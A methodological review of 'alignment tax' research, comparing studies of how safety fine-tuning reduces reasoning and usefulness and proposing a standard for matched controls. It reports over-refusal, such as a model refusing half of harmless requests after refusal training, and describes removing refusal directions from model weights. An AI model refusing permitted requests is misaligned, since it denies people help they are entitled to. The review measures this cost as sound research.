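The 31-point loss from short refusals was larger than the 23-point gain from reasoning training. Nearly half of the 7-point loss from SafeChain came from three AIME problems. After training on SafeChain, the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test requests, so the two datasets can't be ranked by their tax.

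Results from the other two models suggest that safety content is not the whole cause. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, which is two questions. The researchers guessed that this was because a larger model from the same DeepSeek family had generated SafeChain, and training on familiar text does less damage. But the DeepSeek model's harmful answers also fell by only 9 percentage points, so its GPQA loss may have been small because it learned little from the training.

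The study had no neutral control. Adding one would have taken little compute, since training took ten minutes on eight GPUs for the short refusals and fifteen for SafeChain.

### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess about familiar text. They had s1.1-7B, the model they were about to train, rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or discussed the rewriting task, they kept the original. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones, using the same settings.

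Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 on four tests of reasoning and knowledge and 38.3 on three safety tests.

| Safety dataset | Capability, original text | Capability, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

This is close to a comparison at equal safety. Rewriting removed 77% of the tax with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1, whose examples contain long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DirectRefusal lost 21 points with the original text and 8 with the rewritten text, but the rewritten text also gave it a safety score 3 points lower.

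Two further experiments with DirectRefusal varied the amount of unfamiliar text. In the first, Xie and colleagues raised the number of original examples from 100 to 600, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. More examples also meant more training, which might have lowered accuracy by itself. The second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the total at 600 and varying the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% with all of them rewritten.

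Both experiments included a model trained on 600 original examples, and it scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. The two conditions were supposedly identical, so a gap of nearly 13 points suggests a lot of random variation. The 37-point gain from rewriting is probably too large to be chance, but STAR-1's 3-point gain might be chance.

### Safety content or unfamiliar text

Rewriting the examples changes more than their familiarity to the model. The original DirectRefusal examples repeat one sentence of reasoning 1,000 times, while the rewritten ones vary it. Some rewritten answers are also more helpful, such as one that refuses to explain how to sell drugs online but suggests selling e-books or courses instead. Having another model rewrite the same examples with the same instructions would isolate the effect of familiarity. If training on those versions preserved reasoning equally well,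 the benefit would come from variety or helpfulness.

A control with neutral fine-tuning in the same format would separate the effect of safety content from that of everything else. For DirectRefusal, the control would use 1,000 harmless questions, each with one fixed sentence of reasoning, such as "I can answer this question!", and a brief answer by whoever wrote the refusals. Training a second neutral copy on the model's own rewrites would complete a two-by-two design.

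| | Original text | Text rewritten by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety content | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Neutral content | not tested | not tested |

If the first neutral copy also scored about 18.5, the refusals would have done no more damage than neutral text in the same format. If it stayed near 57.8, the safety content would have caused the drop, at least in that format. The existing evidence suggests that the main cause with DirectRefusal was the text rather than its safety content. This fits earlier findings that models trained on their own answers lose less safety (Fraser and colleagues) and forget less (*RL's Razor*). The 9 points still missing after rewriting could come from the safety content or from fine-tuning in general.

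Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing or unreadable answers rather than lost skill. In R1-ACT, 859 of the 959 examples are harmful requests for which the final answer is blank. The model trained on the original R1-ACT text scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten choices and guessing would get about 10%. It must therefore often have failed to give an answer the testers could read, perhaps because it had learned to leave the answer blank. The control scored 28.7%, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The limit of 5,000 tokens per reply may have cut off its reasoning.

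Xie and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model refused none of them. After training on DirectRefusal, it refused half, which for many users would be worse than a lower maths score. Training on only ten of the examples caused almost as much over-refusal, but it also raised the safety score to 89.3. These tests did not include models trained on rewritten text, so rewriting may not have removed this part of the alignment tax.

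### Low-rank training

If most of the damage is avoidable, a gentler way of training might avoid it without new data. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the short refusals of DirectRefusal but trained with LoRA. This method freezes each of the model's weight matrices, W, and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns has 70 million weights, but at rank 1, LoRA trains only 19,000 numbers to correct it.

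Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared rank-1 LoRA with full fine-tuning on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both methods made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning clearly reduced accuracy in maths, science and coding, while LoRA kept it close to the original level. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on coding, the 8-billion-parameter model lost a little on AIME, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly.

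The safety match is fairly good, because the researchers plotted safety against accuracy after every pass through the data instead of comparing two final models. But they tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks. They also didn't measure over-refusal, although the same dataset made Xie and colleagues' model refuse half of the harmless requests.

The two methods update very different numbers of weights, which is the difference the test is meant to measure. The tuning should have been equal, but LoRA had ten passes and ten saved versions to choose from, while full fine-tuning had five of each. Full fine-tuning may also have trained for much too long even in its first pass, since Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to get most of the safety gain. A fairer test would save several versions during that first pass and search for the best learning rate for each method.

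Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain LoRA's success with a simplified linear model. If LoRA's rank is higher than the safety task needs, the excess can damage the original skill, by an amount limited to roughly

damage ≤ C × (excess rank) / (dimension of the original skill)

where C is the error of a model that has lost the skill completely. If safety needs rank 1, LoRA has rank 4 and reasoning is spread over 100 dimensions, the damage is at most about 3% of C. However, the derivation assumes that safety and the original skill use entirely separate directions. In Young's geometric theory, that is a tax rate of zero. The result therefore explains how full fine-tuning can create an unnecessary tax, but it can't show that real models have no necessary one.

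The theory also predicts that LoRA will work less well when the original skill is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. This fits the prediction, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so its size could also be the reason.

When Xie and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA at rank 16, training on the original DirectRefusal text left accuracy at 58.0 and the average safety score unchanged at 38.3, so the model had apparently learned nothing about refusing. Training on rewritten text raised the safety score to 98.7, with accuracy at 59.2, slightly above the original model's. That is the best combination in either study, but it is hard to see why rewriting the text would make such a large difference, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman had taught models to refuse using the original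 text and an even lower rank.

### Choosing which attention heads to train

Each attention layer of a language model has many heads, which specialise in different tasks. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, tried to find the heads that safety training could change with the least damage. Their models were ordinary instruction-tuned ones, not reasoning models. For each head they calculated a conflict score:

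conflict = (1 − cos θ)/2 × exp(G − S)

θ is the angle between the change that would make the model safer and the change that would improve its general skills. G and S rank the head by how much general accuracy and refusals change when the researchers switch it off. A head scores high if the two goals pull it in opposite directions and general skills depend on it.

Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned all the heads, a random quarter of them, or the quarter with the lowest conflict. They trained on 10,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. Each cell gives average capability, then average safety.

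| Model | Before training | All heads | Random quarter | Lowest-conflict quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 / 67.2 | 36.8 / 90.6 | 57.8 / 94.4 | 61.3 / 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 / 57.3 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 / 50.1 | 26.1 / 73.0 | 30.9 / 66.1 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

The random quarter is a good control because it has the same number of trainable weights as the chosen quarter. Training it recovered 74% to 88% of the capability that the full method recovered, so training fewer heads matters much more than choosing the right ones. On Qwen and Mistral, the models with a chosen quarter trained were 7 to 8 points less safe than those with all heads trained. A shorter run on all heads might also have kept more capability at that lower level of safety.

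All the runs used the same learning rate, and each result was averaged over three random seeds. The same rate may not suit both training a quarter of the heads and training all of them. When Cai and colleagues trained three-quarters of Llama's heads, capability was 56 to 58, depending on which heads they left out. When they trained the last quarter as well, it fell to 36.8. Such a sudden drop suggests that the full run failed in a way that better tuning might have prevented. In examples from the fully trained models, one reply to a maths problem gave only a wrong number, with no working, and another refused to calculate a babysitter's pay.

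The paper already included a stronger baseline, PCGrad, a training method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with general skills. With PCGrad, Llama's capability score was 59.7 when all heads were trained and 64.8 when only the chosen quarter were trained. Safety was almost the same, so choosing heads raised capability by about 5 points. On Qwen, the two capability scores were equal, and training only the chosen quarter was 3 points safer.

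The choice of heads also depended on the questions used to calculate the conflict score, which came from MMLU, one of the four capability tests. When the researchers used GSM8K questions instead, Llama's lowest-conflict quarter of heads scored 54.7, while the next quarter scored 62.1. The calculation takes about a minute per head with 100 questions, or 17 GPU-hours for Llama's 1,024 heads, and this time should count toward the method's compute. The researchers could have trained a neutral control on the harmless half of their dataset without collecting new data.

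### Usefulness in different languages

The studies above measured the tax mostly with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, instead measured the loss of usefulness on harmless requests that sound dangerous. They define safety cost as how often a judge, GPT-5-mini, rates an unaligned model's answer as more helpful than the aligned model's. A rate of 50% means the two are equally helpful. They used 300 English requests and translated them into five other languages.

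The unaligned models were edited copies of the aligned ones. The editing method finds a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then removes that direction from the weights. The edited model rarely refuses, and the method requires no further training. The columns for other languages show the difference from English in percentage points.

| Model | Cost in English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
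|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | +16.1 | +20.1 | +19.3 | +20.1 | +21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | +5.6 | +11.6 | +12.9 | +12.2 | +12.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | −6.0 | +1.8 | +4.6 | +3.8 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | −1.8 | −10.4 | −13.3 | −13.6 | −12.4 |

The alignment tax was higher in other languages than in English for Gemma and Qwen2.5, almost the same on average for Llama, and lower for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it is consistently higher for speakers of other languages. They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that works less well outside English. But Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 3% to 10% of harmful requests in the other languages, compared with 7% in English, so its safety was not much weaker on that test.

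The levels are even harder to interpret than the differences. Gemma and Qwen2.5 have average costs below 50% in every language, which means the judge usually preferred the aligned model. Damage to the reference models from the editing is a more likely explanation than a negative tax. On ordinary multilingual tests, the edited Gemma scored 62.2 and the aligned one 66.0. On the hardest set of English requests, the judge preferred the edited Gemma only 24% of the time, even though it refused none of the requests and the aligned one refused 22%.

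The edited version of Llama gave unsafe answers to only 30% of harmful English requests, compared with 66% to 84% for the other edited models. Much of Llama's safety training had evidently survived the editing, which would make its alignment tax look smaller. None of these references therefore differs from its aligned model only in safety training. The comparison measures the effect of removing refusals from a finished model, but safety training may also have changed the model's tone, caveats and level of detail.

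The differences between languages are more reliable, because damage that affects every language equally cancels out. To check for unequal damage, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary requests. The average gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma, and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5. So roughly a third of Gemma's gap is unrelated to requests that sound dangerous, but the rest probably reflects how the model handles them. The gap also shrank by about 30% when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

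Another comparison used two models trained without any editing. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base and were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. The control was then trained on 20,000 more examples without safety content, and the aligned model on 20,000 safety examples. With this neutral fine-tuning baseline, the measured alignment tax was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% across four other languages. The English test used 300 requests, so the standard error is at most 2.9 percentage points, and the result is evidence of a real loss for this pair of models.

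The match is still incomplete. The safety examples were all in English, while the control's extra examples covered six languages and came from different sources. The aligned model was therefore trained on more English and less text in the other languages, and the style of its training answers may have affected the judge's preferences. A closer control would have used 20,000 harmless English examples by the same writers.

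### The studies side by side

The last column of the table gives the strongest conclusion that each comparison supports.

| Study | Control | Was the data matched? | Was safety matched? | Repeated runs | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Tax* | Model before safety training | No, the control had no further training | No, the two datasets reached very different levels | None reported | The whole procedure can greatly reduce reasoning |
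| Xie and colleagues | Same training on the original text | Same examples, but rewriting also changed variety and content | Nearly | None reported | The way safety examples are written strongly affects the tax |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Full fine-tuning | Same refusals, but twice as many passes for LoRA | Yes, for direct harmful requests | Eight answers per question | Refusal training need not reduce reasoning as much as full fine-tuning does |
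| Cai and colleagues | All heads, and a random quarter | Yes | Roughly on Llama, but not against all heads on Qwen or Mistral | Three seeds, averaged | Training fewer heads preserves capability, and choosing them helps a little more |
| Yoon and colleagues, edited models | Aligned model with refusals removed | No training involved | Roughly, between languages | One edited model per family | Refusal behaviour affects usefulness unequally across languages in some models |
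| Yoon and colleagues, trained pair | Neutral fine-tuning | Same amount, but different languages and sources | Not applicable | One run each | Safety data probably made one small model less useful in English |

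## A standard for matched comparisons

There is no accepted standard for measuring an alignment tax, so the one below is a new proposal. It starts from the wording of the claim, because "scores did not fall" needs much less evidence than "improves capability".

| Claim | Control | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Scores did not fall" | The model before the intervention | Same questions and test conditions, and an upper limit on the loss that is below a margin fixed in advance |
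| "The safety content costs nothing" | Neutral fine-tuning | Same amount of data and tuning, several training runs on each side, and an upper limit below the margin |
| "Costs less than method B at equal safety" | Method B | A strength sweep for both methods, held-out safety tests, over-refusal rates, and an interval for the difference in tax entirely below zero |
| "Costs nothing at larger scale" | A matched control at each of several sizes | An upper limit below the margin at every size, and an accurate forecast for a larger pair that the researchers left out of the fit |
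| "Improves capability" | Neutral fine-tuning | Same data, tuning and repeated runs, an interval for the tax entirely below zero, and evidence that the model became safer |

For a change in architecture, the control is the same model without the change. A developer who says that safety work is the best way to improve capability also has to show that it improves capability more than the best other use of the same budget. For claims about savings, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* counts a method as more efficient only if its results are non-inferior and it clearly uses less of at least one resource, such as GPU time.

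Claims about scale need a larger test pair because effects often change with size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) retested training algorithms whose inventors had reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. With careful tuning of both AdamW and the alternatives, the speedups were smaller, and they shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of two algorithms could also reverse late in training, so researchers should compare finished runs.

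### The procedure

1. State the question. Write down the sentence the study is meant to support and find its row in the table.
2. Choose the control that answers the question. If two questions matter, train two controls.
3. Fix the margin. Base it on what users would notice or a budget allows, and record it with a date. A margin chosen later makes the test exploratory, which is how *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use software tools, labels a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in.
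4. Draw up the resource account. List compute, parameters, data, labels, help from other models and failed runs for both sides. Where an exact match is impossible, set a tolerance in advance.
5. Set equal tuning budgets. Pick each winner on validation data and use the test questions once. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found that overrunning the time limit and selecting on test scores both inflated the lead of automated tuning methods. It recommends reporting the search time each method really used.
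6. Freeze the test conditions. Fix the questions, software, token limit and answer parser, and give both models the same number of tries at finding good prompts and sampling settings.
7. Sweep the intervention's strength. Test at least three settings, and measure harmful answers and over-refusal at each.
8. Repeat the training runs on both sides with new random seeds. A small pilot will show how many are necessary.
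9. Report the gap with its interval and compute multiplier, whether or not the result passes.

The team should put its decisions from the first six steps in a dated public file before it tests the final models.

### A one-page reporting form

| Line | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence under test |
| Treated model | Starting model, intervention and strength |
| Control | What it received in place of the intervention |
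| Margin | Size, reason and date |
| Resources | Every entry in the resource account, for both sides |
| Known mismatches | Each remaining difference, and which side it favours |
| Tuning | Number of configurations on each side, and the data used to choose between them |
| Test conditions | Questions, prompts, sampling settings, token limit and parser |
| Safety | Harmful answers and over-refusal, at each strength |
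| Training runs | Number on each side, and the standard deviation between them |
| Result | Tax, 95% interval, and upper limit against the margin |
| Compute multiplier | Value, interval, and how the team measured the slope |
| Conclusion | The strongest claim that the evidence supports |

### A worked study

In this invented study, a team fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 30,000 ordinary questions meant to preserve other skills. The team tries 20 configurations and publishes the one with the best test score. That model scores 61.0 on 6,000 questions, compared with 60.0 for the starting model, and the team announces that safety training improves capability.

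The starting model had no extra data and no tuning. For a matched baseline, the team trains a control model on the same 30,000 ordinary questions and 10,000 additional harmless ones, with answers by the same writer in the same format.

| Comparison | Treated | Control | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, against the starting model | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Control gets the same amount of data | 61.0 | 60.8 | −0.2 |
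| Control also gets 20 configurations | 61.0 | 61.7 | +0.7 |
| Eight new runs of each winner, on new questions | 60.4 | 61.1 | +0.7 |

The extra data accounts for most of the published gain. The control scores 60.8 when trained once at its default settings, so the tax at that stage is −0.2 points. Trying the same 20 configurations raises the control's best score to 61.7, which turns the gain into a 0.7-point loss. Because both winning scores are partly due to luck, the team retrains each winning configuration eight times and tests the models on 6,000 new questions. Both scores drop by 0.6 points, so the tax remains 0.7 points.

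The standard error comes from the formula for repeated runs. Suppose the variance between questions is 0.02, the variance in each model's answers is 0.04, and the standard deviation between training runs is 0.4 points, or 0.004:

SE² = 0.02/6,000 + 0.08/(6,000 × 8) + 2 × 0.004²/8 = 0.000009

The standard error is therefore 0.003, or 0.3 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.3 points, and the upper limit for the non-inferiority test is 0.7 + 1.645 × 0.3, or 1.2 points.

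The team finds the compute multiplier by applying the neutral fine-tuning to smaller models from the same family. These models' scores rise by 2 points with each doubling of pretraining compute, so a loss of 0.7 points corresponds to a multiplier of 2^(0.7/2), or about 1.27.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Safety training improves capability" |
| Treated model | Seven-billion-parameter chat model, with 10,000 safety examples and 30,000 ordinary ones |
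| Control | Same model, with 10,000 neutral examples in place of the safety ones |
| Margin | 1 point, or about $4,000 a month in staff time, fixed before the control's first run |
| Resources | 20 million tokens and 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run on each side; same writer for all answers |
| Known mismatches | Safety answers are 5% shorter, which may favour the control |
| Tuning | 20 configurations each, chosen on the original test questions |
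| Test conditions | 6,000 new questions, one answer each, 8,000-token limit, same parser, best of three prompts for each model |
| Safety | Harmful answers: 30% for the control, then 18%, 9% and 6% with 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 safety examples. Over-refusal: 2%, 3%, 4% and 6% |
| Training runs | Eight each at full strength, three at each weaker setting; standard deviation 0.4 points |
| Result | Tax 0.7 points (0.1 to 1.3); the upper limit of 1.2 fails the 1-point margin |
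| Compute multiplier | 1.27 (1.04 to 1.57), leaving out uncertainty in the slope |
| Conclusion | "The safety content costs about 0.7 points" |

At the weaker settings, neutral examples replace the missing safety ones, so the total number of examples stays the same. With 5,000 safety examples, the tax is 0.4 points. That looks like a good trade, but three runs are too few to distinguish 0.4 from 0.7.

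On the new questions, the starting model again scores 60.0, and the retrained models still average 0.4 points more. The upper limit on any loss is about 0.2 points, so the team can truthfully say that scores did not fall.

### A cheaper version for small teams

The worked study needs 62 training runs of the main model, or roughly 36 GPU-hours if each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. A small team could try five configurations on each side and retrain each winner three times, for a total of 16 runs. It can skip the strength sweep and the compute multiplier if it makes no claim about either.

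With 1,319 questions, as in GSM8K, and the same variances as before, this version can support a margin of about 1.7 points at 80% power. Sampling four answers to each question reduces the margin to about 1.4 points. The team could then report that the safety content lowers the score by less than 2 points in the model it tested.

Small teams often substitute a cheaper experiment for the one they care about. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that the substitute can measure something different. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same text several times to stand in for pretraining, where the model trains on most text only once. Repetition makes the model memorise more, so these experiments overestimate how much private text a pretrained model would leak. A team that tests a pretraining method through fine-tuning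 should limit its claims to fine-tuning.

Small studies will often be inconclusive, and researchers should report them that way. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tested whether several AI agents handle tax questions better than one. To match resources, the researchers gave the single agent a larger token budget, with a preset tolerance of 10%. It still scored 6.5 points lower than the multi-agent system, but with only 40 cases they could not rule out the budget as the explanation, and they reported the result as inconclusive.

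### A version for readers of a published paper

Even without the missing control, readers can work out which claim the published one supports. If the control is the starting model, the paper can show at most that scores did not fall. They can then fill in the form from the paper and treat each line left blank as a possible explanation for the result.

If the paper has no margin, the reader can calculate the smallest one the data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, presents its results this way. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions, with one answer each,

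smallest margin = T + 1.645 × √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

If the control scores 70% and the treated model 69% on 1,000 questions, the smallest margin is 1 + 3.4, or 4.4 points. The true figure for these two models is usually lower because they answered the same questions, but the formula leaves out variation between training runs.

Filling in a missing control with another organisation's score is risky. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time.

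### Three objections

Few developers could afford to train a frontier model twice. König and colleagues call controlled experiments at that scale prohibitively expensive and say that researchers use smaller models instead. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But such predictions often fail when the training recipe changes, and several studies found that a scaling law holds only for the mix of training data it was fitted on. A safety method that changes the data therefore needs its own scaling curve, alongside one for the control. A developer without a full-size control can report the tax at the sizes it tested and label any estimate for larger models a forecast.

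A matched comparison takes much less compute when the intervention comes after pretraining, because both models can start from the same pretrained model. OpenAI's beneficial-trait study had a compute-matched control of this kind.

AI can also reduce the labour. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from published scientific studies, using scripts that ran for at most 30 minutes without a GPU. The typical baseline recovered 95.5% of the published model's advantage over a trivial guess, and in 12 studies the baseline matched or beat the published model, though the agent could read the published score for most tasks. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents improved the published baseline on all 20 scientific benchmarks, often by tuning hyperparameters, so they could probably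 tune controls as well. Neither approach makes a large training run cheaper.

Another objection is that no match is uniquely right. This is true, so a paper should report more than one. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reported both of two defensible summaries of its data and found that switching between them moved the result by 2.33% of its scale. The choice of match hardly matters if an interpretable model has a tax of 0.5 points at equal parameters and 0.8 at equal compute, but if the figures are −1 and 2, it determines whether there appears to be a tax, and the abstract should give both.

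A narrow match is also fine when the claim is equally narrow. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve training algorithms. It runs the original code and the agent's code for twelve hours each, on the same hardware and with the same evaluator, and makes no claim about human experts.

Developers may reply that they sell a whole product and don't care which part of the training improved it. Medical researchers have long distinguished between testing whether one part of a treatment works and choosing which whole treatment to offer. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells an example from the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch, about a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make it work better. Researchers who want to know whether the drug works have the control group wait 30 days before radiotherapy. If they want to know which treatment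 to offer, they give the control group radiotherapy immediately, as doctors normally would.

According to *Making trials matter*, clinicians most often criticize trials for neglecting whether the results apply in practice. So a company choosing between two products should compare the whole products. But that comparison doesn't show whether the company should change the safety part. In the worked study, the product improved by 0.4 points even though the safety content lowered performance by 0.7 points. A team that knew only the first number would have no reason to look for a safety method that reduced performance less.

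### What existing checklists lack

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors state how they chose hyperparameters, what their error bars measure, and how much compute they used, including whether failed experiments added to it. They may answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist has no question about a margin or about whether the control had the same data or tuning. Authors could therefore answer "yes" throughout and still compare a model tuned 50 times with one tuned three times.

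The checklist for the AutoML conference comes closer. As reproduced in *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025), it asks whether all methods had the same evaluation protocol, data and available resources. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, go further. They count tuning as part of a method's cost, so a method that runs k searches, validates each result and trains the winner has a total cost of

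k × (T_search + T_validation) + T_final

They also cite an image-recognition study in which better training procedures added 3% to accuracy, while choosing the best network design added less than 1%. Their 14 practices cover most of the resource and tuning steps proposed here. They don't include a non-inferiority margin or a comparison at equal safety, neither of which is needed to search for accurate networks.

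Other standards cover how to document a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) addresses developers' reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and Reuel and colleagues combine details of the benchmark, the model and the test run in one record. Good records of two separate tests would make mismatches easier to find, but would not make the models comparable.

Checklists also depend on honest and careful answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that when NeurIPS introduced an earlier version of its checklist in 2019, 36% of submissions had error bars marked as not applicable, and only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution".

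The form proposed here has the same weakness. Publishing question-by-question results would help, because anyone could then recalculate the tax and its interval. A public registry would also help. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that medical journals have required clinical trials to be registered since 2005. Registration would show when a team fixed its margin, but not whether the margin was sensible. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review of medical studies, found that nearly all the studies stated a margin but only half justified its size.
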